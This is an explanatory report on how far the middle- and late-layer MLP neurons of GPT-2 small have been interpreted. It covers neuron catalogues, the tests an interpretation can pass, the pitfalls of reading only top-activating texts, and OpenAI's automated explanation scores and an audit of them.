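# Uninterpreted middle- and late-layer MLP neurons in GPT-2 small

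## GPT-2 small's MLP neurons and what it takes to interpret one

GPT-2 small is a language model, a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. OpenAI published it in 2019 as the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It remains a standard model in interpretability, where researchers try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, because its weights are public and it is tiny by current standards, so one person can study all of it. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, which distributes the weights, shows about 10.1 million downloads in a single month.

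Nearly half of GPT-2 small's parameters (the numbers learned in training) belong to units called MLP neurons. For most of these neurons beyond the first few layers, nobody has published an explanation that has passed a demanding test.

Sources disagree about how many parameters GPT-2 small has. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which introduced GPT-2, gave 117 million. OpenAI later attributed that figure to a counting error and corrected it to 124 million. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which studied copies of GPT-2 that other researchers had retrained from new random starting points, lists 160 million for the same architecture, probably because it counts one shared matrix twice. An online calculator, *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, gives 124,439,808, of which 56.7 million are in the MLP layers.

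### From the residual stream to a single neuron

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time. For each token, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice, so the final vector is the starting one plus everything the layers added. First, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step processes each token's vector separately. Both steps work on a normalised copy of the vector, shifted and rescaled to a standard size.

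After layer 11, the model normalises the residual stream one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This produces 50,257 scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

The MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalised stream at one token. W_in has 3,072 rows of 768 numbers, and each row belongs to one neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a unit that takes in many numbers and outputs one, and that is all the word means here. The neuron multiplies x by its row, its input weights, and adds a bias. It then passes the sum through the function GELU. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. W_out holds a second set of 768 numbers for the same neuron, its output weights, and the neuron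 adds these to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The input weights therefore settle when a neuron fires, and the output weights settle what happens to the stream when it does.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total, of which 24,576 are in layers 4 to 11. Each neuron has 1,537 parameters of its own. Neuron 2123 of layer 11 is usually written L11 N2123.

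*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. The function leaves large positive values of z almost unchanged and maps large negative values close to zero.

A made-up neuron in a stream of three numbers instead of 768 shows the steps. Let its input weights be (0.8, −0.6, 0.4), its bias −1.2 and its output weights (0.5, 0, −2). At a token where x is (1, −2, 0.5), the weighted sum is 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, and the bias brings it down to 1. TensorFlow's *tf.nn.gelu*, the reference page for the function in a widely used software library, lists GELU(1) as 0.841, so the neuron adds 0.841 times its output weights. Two other tokens give quite different results:

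| x at the token | Weighted sum plus bias | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 0.5) | 1 | 0.841 | (0.42, 0, −1.68) |
| (1, 1, 0) | −1 | −0.159 | (−0.08, 0, 0.32) |
| (−1.5, 1, 0) | −3 | −0.004 | (−0.002, 0, 0.008) |

Suppose a token's unembedding column is (0, 1, −0.5). Its dot product with the neuron's output weights is 1, so each unit of activation raises the token's logit by 1 if we ignore the final normalisation. The neuron makes the token more likely at the first of these positions and slightly less likely at the second.

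That small negative activation is a property of GELU. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the function is below zero for every negative input and returns towards zero as the input falls further. Its minimum, according to *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), is −0.17, at z of about −0.75. A neuron that seems to be off can therefore still push the residual stream slightly in the reverse direction.

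It also means that "fires" needs a threshold, and firing rates from two papers are hard to compare unless their thresholds match. Gurnee and colleagues count any activation above 0. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, a single-author preprint on OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, counts activations above 0.1. By Balogh's figures, L11 N2123 fires on 13.1% of tokens with the threshold at 0.01, 11.3% at 0.1 and 6.2% at 1. Seven neurons in the same layer that are on most of the time fire on an average of 79.2%, 74.5% and 23.4% of tokens at those thresholds.

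Researchers hope to explain an activation by a feature, a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "the previous token was a comma". They usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which may not line up with a single neuron. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons. Some researchers therefore try to find the features directly, instead of studying individual neurons, by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

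### Early, middle and late layers

This report calls layers 0 to 3 early (12,288 neurons), layers 4 to 6 middle (9,216) and layers 7 to 11 late (15,360). These borders follow Balogh and are a convention. He measured how far each MLP layer's output departs from its best linear approximation. The departure barely changes across the first border, from 11.7 in layer 3 to 11.9 in layer 4, then rises with every layer to 44.1 in layer 11. Balogh set the borders according to which layers contain certain patterns of neurons firing together, and even by that criterion layer 0 looks more like a late layer than an early one.

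Other authors divide the model differently. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, tend to give depth as a fraction of the model. They report that neurons which promote a particular set of tokens become common after about the halfway point, which in GPT-2 small falls inside the middle group. Most of their detailed results come from GPT-2 medium, whose layer numbers can't be compared directly with those of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so a neuron in its layer 5 is proportionally about as deep as one in layer 2 or 3 of GPT-2 small.

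### Four tests for an interpretation

A proposed explanation of a neuron, such as "fires on the names of months", could be right about several separate things, and being right about one is only weak evidence that it is right about the others.

The least demanding check is the top-text test, which is whether the description fits the top-activating texts, the passages in a dataset on which the neuron's activation is highest. Feucht and Bau trace this approach to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 searched for the inputs that maximise the output of units in image networks. For a language model, the test takes little compute and a person can judge the result quickly. But the sample is very small and includes only the strongest activations. L11 N2123 fires about 56,500 times in Balogh's 500,000 tokens, so a page with its twenty strongest examples would show 0.04% of those occasions.

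A prediction test asks for more. The account has to give the neuron's activation over its whole range, weak and negative values included, on text that played no part in writing the account. Gurnee and colleagues do something close to this. They mark every token with y = 1 if the explanation applies and y = 0 if it does not, and then compute how much of the variance in the activations v the marking removes:

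variance explained = 1 − [(1 − β) · Var(v | y = 0) + β · Var(v | y = 1)] / Var(v)

Here β is the share of tokens with y = 1. A score of 1 means that the explanation fully determines the activation, and 0 means that the explanation doesn't help predict the activation. Their explanations are yes-or-no labels, such as whether a token contains a digit. The usual measure for prose explanations is the simulation score, the correlation between the real activations and those that a language model predicts from the explanation.

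Both of these tests concern when a neuron fires, while an effect test concerns what its firing does to later layers or to the model's output. A shortcut for a neuron near the end of the model is to multiply its output weights by the unembedding and see which logits rise and fall. Using this method on a retrained GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050. The shortcut is less reliable for a neuron in layer 4, because seven more layers modify the residual stream before the unembedding.

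Finally, in an intervention test, researchers use the account to predict what will change when they alter the neuron, then check the prediction. They usually ablate the neuron by setting its activation to zero or to its average and running the model again, but they can also fix it at another value. Feucht and Bau describe a clear success from an image classifier, where removing a single unit that had looked like a snow detector cut the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%.

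The usual measure of a language model's performance is perplexity, the exponential of its average loss. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 32 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, about that of a choice among 32 equally likely tokens. Balogh measured 32.3 for GPT-2 small on text from Wikipedia. Radford and colleagues reported 37.50 on the same dataset, but they prepared the text and counted its units differently, so comparing percentage changes within one set-up is safer than comparing raw values across papers.

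### How a good-looking account can fail

If a neuron in layer 9 has its twenty highest activations on the names of months, anyone who reads those passages will write that it "fires on months". This description passes the top-text test because it fits all twenty passages.

Suppose a new text has 10,000 tokens. Ten are names of months, and the neuron's activation on each is 6. On another 500, a mixture of city names, surnames in lists and opening words like "however", the activation is 2. On the rest it is treated as 0. The month explanation is exactly right about its ten tokens, but by the formula above it explains only about 15% of the variance, and it misses 98% of the tokens on which the neuron fires.

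The month account also predicts the neuron's effects poorly. Suppose the neuron's output weights add 0.3 to the logit of the comma for each unit of activation and barely change the logit of any number. An activation of 2 then multiplies the odds of a comma by about 1.8. The month account would instead predict higher logits for day numbers, as in "March 12". It would also predict that zeroing the neuron worsens the model's guesses after "March", but in this invented case zeroing it leaves the probabilities of day numbers unchanged and worsens the prediction of commas after city names. "A comma may come next" would have been a much better description, but reading twenty passages about months would not have led anyone to it.

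L11 N2123, which Balogh labels an "exception handler", is a real but less tidy case. It fires on 80.7% of the tokens for which the layer's computation is most strongly nonlinear and on only 0.4% of those for which it is closest to linear. It also fires less often when more of the seven usually-on neurons are on, falling from 94.7% of tokens when none is on to 56.5% when two are and 0.5% when all seven are. Still, about a third of its firings coincide with those of neuron 2, one of the seven, though this is less than half the overlap expected by chance. This account of when the neuron fires is unusually specific, but it is phrased in terms of other neurons, not the text. Balogh derived verbal labels for the layer's neurons from the tokens on which they fire most, and cautions that nobody has validated them independently.

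Balogh also describes N2123 as triggering the layer's full nonlinear computation. If that were literally true, zeroing the neuron should noticeably worsen the model's predictions. When he zeroed it, perplexity changed by less than 0.1%, and he concluded that the neuron indicates the layer's state without causing it. That seems the natural reading, but the measurement is coarse. Zeroing all 3,072 neurons of layer 11 together raises perplexity by 16.9%, or roughly 0.006% per neuron if the effect were evenly divided, which it surely isn't. N2123 could have several times the average effect and still change perplexity by less than 0.1%. A small effect also doesn't refute an interpretation that predicts no change. The result is evidence against the claim that N2123 triggers the computation, but not against the description of when it fires.

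Here, a neuron is uninterpreted if no explanation of it has passed a test beyond the top-text test, either because the proposed explanations failed or because nobody tested them further. A neuron can therefore have a label and still be uninterpreted.

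## What neuron catalogues show

The easiest way to study a single neuron in GPT-2 small is to look it up in a neuron catalogue, a website or tool that gives each neuron a page showing the texts that activate it most. Catalogues cover every layer, so every neuron in layers 4 to 11 has a page in at least one of them. That page is usually enough for a top-text test, but rarely for anything more demanding.

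### Building a catalogue

A researcher chooses a large collection of text and splits it into passages. A program then runs the model on each passage and reads every neuron's activation at every token. It can't store all of these numbers, so it keeps a short list of passages for each neuron and replaces an entry whenever it finds a passage with a higher activation. Each final list becomes a web page, usually with colours marking how strongly the neuron activated on each token.

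Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, released the neuron catalogue Neuroscope in 2022. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), which introduced a tool that combines data from several catalogues, reports that Neuroscope used 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText for the GPT-2 models, split into passages of 1,024 tokens. OpenWebText is a public recreation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so 9 billion tokens produce about 330 trillion activations. Each neuron's page shows only its activations in the 20 passages where it activated most strongly.

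Neuroscope covers all the layers of 25 models, including four versions of GPT-2, but its pages show little besides the passages themselves. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a catalogue for a newer type of model, still lists Neuroscope among the existing tools but notes that nobody updates it to cover newer models. This matters little for GPT-2 small, because the model's weights haven't changed since 2019.

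Neuronpedia, a site by the developer Johnny Lin, began by asking volunteers to explain neurons. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, it later turned to sparse autoencoders, but its pages for neurons in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small were still online in 2026. According to its front page that year, the site had data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models. A neuron's page lists the labels that users and language models have written for it, and has places for activating texts and comments. Visitors can also type in a sentence to see whether the neuron fires. The index page for layer 5 doesn't name the corpus the texts come from, but it is probably OpenWebText, which Neuronpedia gives as the source for a learned feature of the same model.

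OpenAI has released two sets of neuron data that are easy to confuse. The first came out in 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in "GPT-2". GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has that many neurons, more than eight times as many as GPT-2 small. Garde and colleagues list OpenAI's explanations as available for GPT-2 small as well.

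The second is *Transformer Debugger*, a tool for investigating why a small model outputs one token instead of another. It includes a neuron viewer for GPT-2 small. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the viewer shows texts from several ranges of activation, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%, along with a tentative explanation by GPT-4, the tokens that best match the neuron's input and output weights, and a list of related neurons. Users install the software themselves. It fetches its data from public online storage, according to the installation notes reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, so it will work only as long as OpenAI keeps those files there.

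### Some pages from layers 6 and 11

Neuronpedia's labels give a good idea of what browsing these neurons is like. The table compares users' labels for six neurons with those written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model.

| Neuron | Users' labels | GPT-4 Turbo's label |
|---|---|---|
| L6 N0 | Hyphenated words with "on", especially "goings-on"; "on" or "ground" after a dash, and units of time | Words for time or location |
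| L6 N344 | Comma-separated lists; related or similar items | Verbs for actions, and their objects |
| L6 N4 | A repeated passage of text | Letters with numbers; parts of technical words |
| L11 N2172 | "able"/"unable", "said", "up", "have", "addition", "relation", "response", "regard" | Verbs of beginning |
| L11 N2163 | Capital "G"; the token "en"; "enter a"; "judge en" | Titles, positions and locations |
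| L11 N2178 | "current", "already", "no longer"; "the" and "are not" in particular sentences | Online accounts and website functions |

L6 N0 is the clearest of the six. A second machine label, from GPT-4o, is the phrase "goings-on", and two users also mention "on" after a hyphen. But one user added units of time, and GPT-4 Turbo's label also includes time. The neuron may therefore respond to a second group of texts, though this can't be determined from the labels alone.

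L6 N344 is fairly clear too, but the users and GPT-4 Turbo described it differently. A list such as "running, swimming, cycling" fits both descriptions. To tell which is more accurate, someone would have to test the neuron on a list of nouns, or on a sentence with action verbs and no list.

The eight items in the user's label for L11 N2172 have no obvious common meaning, and *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (Lin, 2024) called the neuron highly polysemantic. However, all of these words often come just before "to", as in "able to", "have to", "up to", "in addition to" and "with regard to", and so do verbs of beginning, as in "start to". The neuron may have one fairly simple role, making "to" more likely, and may look like a mixture only because readers focus on the word where it fires. This is a guess based on the labels. A quick first check would be whether the neuron's output weights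 raise the logit of "to".

No similar link is apparent for L11 N2163 or L11 N2178. Neurons whose pages show no pattern at all are harder to find, partly because people rarely label something they can't describe. The nearest example in layers 4 to 11 is L6 N2810. Its only label on Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4 Turbo, is about parts of words and combinations of letters. This label is barely informative, because many of GPT-2's tokens are parts of words.

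Two layer 0 neurons have Neuronpedia labels with no pattern in them, but these labels are weak evidence that the neurons lack one. GPT-4 Turbo labelled L0 N2991 as having activation values that were all zero, and L0 N2771 is labelled "non-responsive". GPT-4 Turbo probably received a list of zeros in both cases, either because the neuron almost never fires or because something went wrong with the data.

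None of the labels discussed here has a score on Neuronpedia. Without other evidence, even L6 N0 is still uninterpreted in the sense used in this report.

### What users and language models make of the same neurons

Users' comments on Neuronpedia suggest that hard-to-interpret neurons are common. One user called a neuron "a polysemantic mess". Another wrote "stumped" and had noticed only that the neuron reacted strongly to full stops. A third saw two separate explanations, unless "shalt thou" and "comes" had something in common. The collected comments don't include neuron numbers, and some are about learned features, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the neurons in any layer is hard to interpret.

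The top texts for one neuron looked like sports reports, but a user noticed in a comment that the weaker examples, including one about ozone levels in Los Angeles, also contained numbers. The user suggested that the neuron might respond to words around numbers, and that sports reports came first because they are full of numbers used in a particular way. Both explanations fit the strongest examples, so telling them apart requires other kinds of text.

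Machine labels can also change with the model that writes them. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4 Turbo labelled L0 N0, an early-layer neuron, as responding to personal names or locations. GPT-5, using the same labelling method, described mentions of a particular NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals or symbols. The two labels overlap only on the player's name. The page shows no score for either label, so it gives no reason to prefer the newer one.

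Lin tried a more systematic comparison. He entered a sentence about Homer's *Odyssey* into Neuronpedia's search, which ran it through GPT-2 small and listed the 25 neurons with the highest activations. He counted a match if the word on which a neuron fired in the sentence resembled the word at the top of its page. Only four of the 25 matched. He then repeated the search for each layer separately:

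| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches out of 25 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

Layer 6 did as well as layer 0, and the sharp drop came only at layer 10, so these results don't show a steady decline with depth. Lin noticed that neurons in layers 10 and 11 tend to have higher activations than those in other layers. These neurons probably filled most of the places in his first search, which would explain why it went so badly.

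The test is informal, with one sentence, one reader and a lenient criterion (a match on a single word), but it uses text that played no part in making the pages. A neuron could fail to match because it responds to several kinds of text and the page shows only the strongest kind. It could also fail because it depends on which word is likely to come next, which comparing the words it fires on would not test. The second explanation seems especially likely in layers 10 and 11, because Gurnee and colleagues found that token-promoting neurons are common late in a model. If so, the three matches in each of those layers partly reflect a poor criterion, and the neurons may be easier to understand than the score suggests.

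While browsing, Lin also found some middle-layer neurons with an apparent theme. He describes L4 N127 as firing on "The" in the titles of films and television shows, L5 N1046 as being about trains and shipping, and L6 N681 as being about people going somewhere together. These are also descriptions of top texts, and he didn't test them further.

### How much the strongest activations miss

A catalogue page would be a good summary of a neuron if most of the neuron's influence came from the few inputs that activate it most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They ablated one unit at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a standard test set. They then ranked the images by the unit's activation and calculated the share of the unit's total effect that came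 from the top-ranked images.

| Images with the highest activation | Average share of a unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| Top 100 images (0.2%) | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% |

If every image had the same effect, the top 15 would account for 0.03% of the total. Their actual share is nearly nine times as large, but someone who perfectly understood the unit's behaviour on those images would still know almost nothing about where the other 99.7% of its effect came from.

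Images that activate a unit less strongly can also show something quite different from its top images. One unit in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so an explanation based on the top images would leave out the animals.

These percentages can't be applied directly to GPT-2 small. ResNet-50 isn't a language model, and the concentration varied a lot even within it. The top tenth of images accounted for 12% of a unit's effect in the first layer and 39% in the last group. The effect of a late neuron in GPT-2 small might be much more concentrated in a few contexts. However, Neuroscope's 20 passages come from about 8.8 million, a share more than 100 times smaller than 15 images were of the test set. They are unlikely to account for most of a typical neuron's effect, but confirming this would require the same measurement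 on GPT-2 small.

A list of top texts can also be repetitive. Lin describes a learned feature in layer 3 whose activation peaks on the word "love" in all 20 of its top texts. The feature stopped firing when he changed "love" to "like", but still fired when he changed it to "hate". He suspected that it and some similar features respond to intense feelings. Nobody could have worked this out from the list, because 20 near-identical examples give little more information than one. Lin proposed grouping similar texts and showing one from each group with a count. This would also help with ordinary neurons.

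Sampling from the whole range of activations is a more direct remedy. The neuron viewer in Transformer Debugger does this for GPT-2 small. OpenAI's earlier data for GPT-2 XL included samples from several ranges and a completely random sample, according to the notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. A reader can use the weaker examples to reject a label that fits only the top of the range. But weak activations are often harder to interpret, so the reader may reject a wrong label without finding a better one.

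Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in a larger model, OLMo-7B, whose most readable behaviour the usual list would have missed. Activations in that model are the product of two numbers, either of which can be positive or negative. The neuron's output weights correspond closely to the word "again". The texts where both numbers were positive had no obvious pattern. Both were negative in about 17% of cases, and the strongest examples of these were places where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once".

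GPT-2 small has a simpler type of neuron, whose negative activations are always slight, so there are no strong negative activations for a list of top texts to miss. The list mainly leaves out weak and moderate positive activations.

### How much depends on the corpus

A neuron's top texts depend on the corpus searched, so another corpus may suggest a different explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. For each of 25 neurons, they collected the ten sentences with the highest activations from each of four corpora and compared the patterns in the four lists.

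The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would show the same pattern every time. One neuron's top sentences were about song lyrics when they came from a collection of questions, historical events when they came from Wikipedia, and taking things out of containers when they came from a collection of books. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have found a simple, convincing explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

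Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representations and to the narrow slice of possible English sentences that any ordinary corpus contains. If a neuron responds to several features and only some of them occur in a given corpus, examples of the strongest one present will fill the top of the list. The researchers found the same illusion for directions that combine several neurons, so a catalogue of directions can have the same problem.

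Their neurons are single coordinates of the 768-number vector that BERT outputs for a sentence. The closest equivalent in GPT-2 small is a coordinate of the residual stream. Unlike such a coordinate, an MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which may lead it to develop a more specific role. The figure of 2.5 therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for GPT-2 small's MLP neurons.

Neuroscope reduces the risk by using OpenWebText, which is broad and resembles GPT-2's own training data, but it doesn't remove the risk. If a neuron responds to several features, the one with the highest activations will still be at the top of its page, and features that are rare in web text may not appear at all. A simple check would be to build a second list for the same neuron from books or computer code and see whether the label still fits. If it didn't, the label would be incomplete, but the neuron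 could still have a single role that the label described badly, as L11 N2172 may.

### Reading a whole layer

No one seems to have examined all 3,072 neurons in a middle or late layer of GPT-2 small by hand and published the share they understood. Lin's per-layer figures are the closest to this in the sources discussed here, but they cover only 25 neurons per layer, all chosen because they fired strongly on one sentence. *Interactive Layerscope* presents a tool that displays the activations of an entire layer at once, with layer 7 as its example. The tool helps users choose which neurons to look at, but it doesn't explain them.

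Gerstner and Schütze put only a few selected neurons on their website, arguing that nobody could look at every neuron in a model. That is reasonable for a model with billions of parameters, but a single reader could get through one layer of GPT-2 small in about 100 hours, at two minutes a page. Reading a random sample of 100 pages would take a little over three hours and would be enough to estimate the share of neurons with a visible pattern to within about ten percentage points.

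Deciding which neurons count as understood would be harder. Two readers could disagree about L6 N344, and a strict reader might reject L6 N0 because of the units of time. Someone looking for a shared meaning would count L11 N2172 as a failure, while someone who noticed "to" might count it as a success. A useful count would need at least two readers working independently, with each label tested on texts its writer hadn't seen.

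## Machine-written explanations and their scores

Labelling the neurons of GPT-2 small by hand is slow, and someone would still have to test the labels. In May 2023 OpenAI published a method that uses language models for both jobs, so a computer can run it on every neuron. One model reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes an explanation of the neuron. Another model tries to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation, and the explanation is scored by how accurate the predictions are.

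OpenAI generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Nearly every published figure comes from that model, not GPT-2 small. Relative to each model's total depth, layer 10 of GPT-2 XL is only about as deep as layer 2 or 3 of GPT-2 small.

### From top texts to a score

In this method, GPT-2 XL is the subject, the model under study. GPT-4 is both the explainer, which writes the explanations, and the simulator, which makes the predictions.

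A program runs a large collection of texts through the subject model and records the activations. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that the collection held 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and that the explainer, GPT-4, saw the five with the highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a summary for a university class, report 50,000 texts and the top 20. By the first account, GPT-4 sees 320 of 3.84 million tokens before it explains a neuron.

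The explainer receives each excerpt as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. It outputs a short phrase, such as "days of the week".

The simulator then receives this phrase and a different excerpt without the activations. For each token, it estimates how likely each whole number from 0 to 10 is to be the neuron's activation. The simulated activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities, as Choi, Huang and colleagues explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), which later built on the method at the research organisation Transluce. For example, if the simulator gives 8 a probability of 0.75 and 0 a probability of 0.25, the simulated activation is 6.

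The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s:

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

where ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose the real activations on six tokens are (0, 0, 5, 0, 1, 0) and the simulated ones are (0, 2, 8, 0, 0, 0). The averages are 1 and 1.67. The top of the fraction comes to 30 and the two sums of squares come to 20 and 51.3, so the score is 30 / √(20 × 51.3), or about 0.94.

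The simulator predicted 8 where the real activation was 5, but this does not by itself lower the score, because correlation ignores overall scale. The score would have been 0.98 without the false prediction of 2 at the second token, even though the simulator completely missed the weak activation at the fifth. An explanation can therefore miss many of the tokens on which a neuron fires and still score well, as long as it captures the strongest activations.

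### Which texts the score covers

The score also depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator is given. Random-only scoring uses random excerpts, while top-and-random scoring adds excerpts that contain some of the neuron's highest activations. According to an audit of the method by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), top-and-random scoring uses five excerpts of each kind.

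Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for mixing. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain no strong activation to predict. And if a neuron is polysemantic, there may be no simple explanation of everything it responds to, but researchers may still want to know whether the method works on the neuron's strongest behaviour.

The invented month neuron from earlier, which also fired weakly on many tokens that weren't months, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a perfect simulator, given the explanation "fires on months", predicts one fixed value for every month and 0 for everything else. It would score about 0.39 on random text and about 0.77 on ten 64-token excerpts, five of them containing one month each. The second score is higher because the mixed set contains far more months than ordinary text does, though the explanation is equally incomplete in both cases.

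A high random-only score is therefore much stronger evidence. OpenAI published a list of GPT-2 XL neurons with such scores. In notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the list's title suggests, with a question mark, that these neurons might be monosemantic.

### The ablation score

Correlation treats an error the same way whether or not the neuron matters at that token. OpenAI's ablation score instead measures what happens to the subject's output when the simulated activations replace the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

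ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the subject model's next-token probabilities on a text x, s(x) is the simulated activations of neuron n, and μ is the neuron's average activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. AvgJSD averages the JSD over the positions in a text, and E averages over texts.

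The denominator is the damage from holding the neuron at its average activation, which takes no understanding of the neuron. Suppose that damage is 0.010 and the damage from using the simulated activations is 0.004. The score is then 1 − 0.004/0.010, or 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does more damage than using the average scores below 0.

The researchers used this measure sparingly because rerunning the subject model on every text for each neuron takes a lot of compute. They found correlation a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case the explainer was producing wording that worked for the simulator but was meaningless to people.

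The ablation score mostly tests how well an explanation predicts when a neuron fires. The neuron's own output weights turn each simulated activation into an effect on the model, so an explanation could score 1 without any information about that effect.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 neurons at or above 0.8, which is less than 0.6% of the model's neurons. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151 and note that the most common scores in OpenAI's layers were mostly close to 0. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the prediction accounts for after the best rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.151 to about 2%.

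Scores fell with depth. Most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons that Lee and colleagues collected were in early layers. High-scoring neurons weren't necessarily important or surprising. OpenAI described most of its well-explained neurons as "not very interesting" and said that GPT-4 had failed to understand many of the interesting ones.

The researchers then asked whether directions in the same layer would be easier to explain than single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, and its activation is the weighted sum of their activations. The researchers started with a random direction, which GPT-4 explained and whose activations it simulated. They then adjusted the weights so that the direction's real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated these steps with a new explanation each time.

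Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found this way in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. About 98.5% of the neurons scored below 0.718.

The comparison favors the directions, because the search adjusted each one to fit its explanation, and a neuron can't be adjusted this way. A high score also doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses the direction for anything. Still, GPT-4 could explain and simulate some directions in layer 10 quite well, so GPT-4's limitations can't fully explain the low scores of the neurons there.

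### Scores on GPT-2 small

OpenAI also compared subject models of different sizes and found that scores fell sharply as the models grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. If the trend holds across the GPT-2 family, neurons in GPT-2 small should have better scores on average than those in GPT-2 XL. That average would not show how much better the scores are in layers 4 to 11, and scores in the later layers could still be very poor.

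According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI released explanations for GPT-2 small on 5 July 2023, using a slightly different method from the one used for GPT-2 XL, so the results aren't directly comparable. The notes don't include an average score. The GPT-2 XL files contain a score for each explanation. If the GPT-2 small files do too, anyone could calculate the average scores for layers 4 to 11 by downloading 24,576 files.

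The activation data contains errors because OpenAI ran the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU instead of the original, as it announced on 30 August 2023. In GPT-2 small, the median error is 0.009, and 1% of errors exceed about 0.084. These errors are unlikely to change which texts activate a neuron most strongly, or to alter a correlation much, since strong activations dominate it. They matter more when counting how often a neuron fires weakly. For example, an error of 0.084 could easily move a token across a threshold of 0.1.

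### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that looked most trustworthy, using 300 neurons drawn at random from those in GPT-2 XL with scores of at least 0.8. They checked each explanation in what they call the observational mode, reading it as the claim that the neuron's activation is above 0 on every text that fits the explanation and on no others.

This claim can fail in two ways, so the researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers excluded the faulty and ambiguous ones.

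The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fitted their explanations (precision), and 50% of the texts on which they fired fitted the explanations (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations did capture something about when the neurons fire.

The individual errors are hard to guess from the explanations. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

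Some of the shortfall comes from the strict threshold, which counts any activation above 0 as firing. A neuron with many faint activations therefore gets low recall even if the explanation describes its strong activations perfectly. The threshold can't explain the low precision, because raising it would only add to the texts that fit an explanation but don't make the neuron fire.

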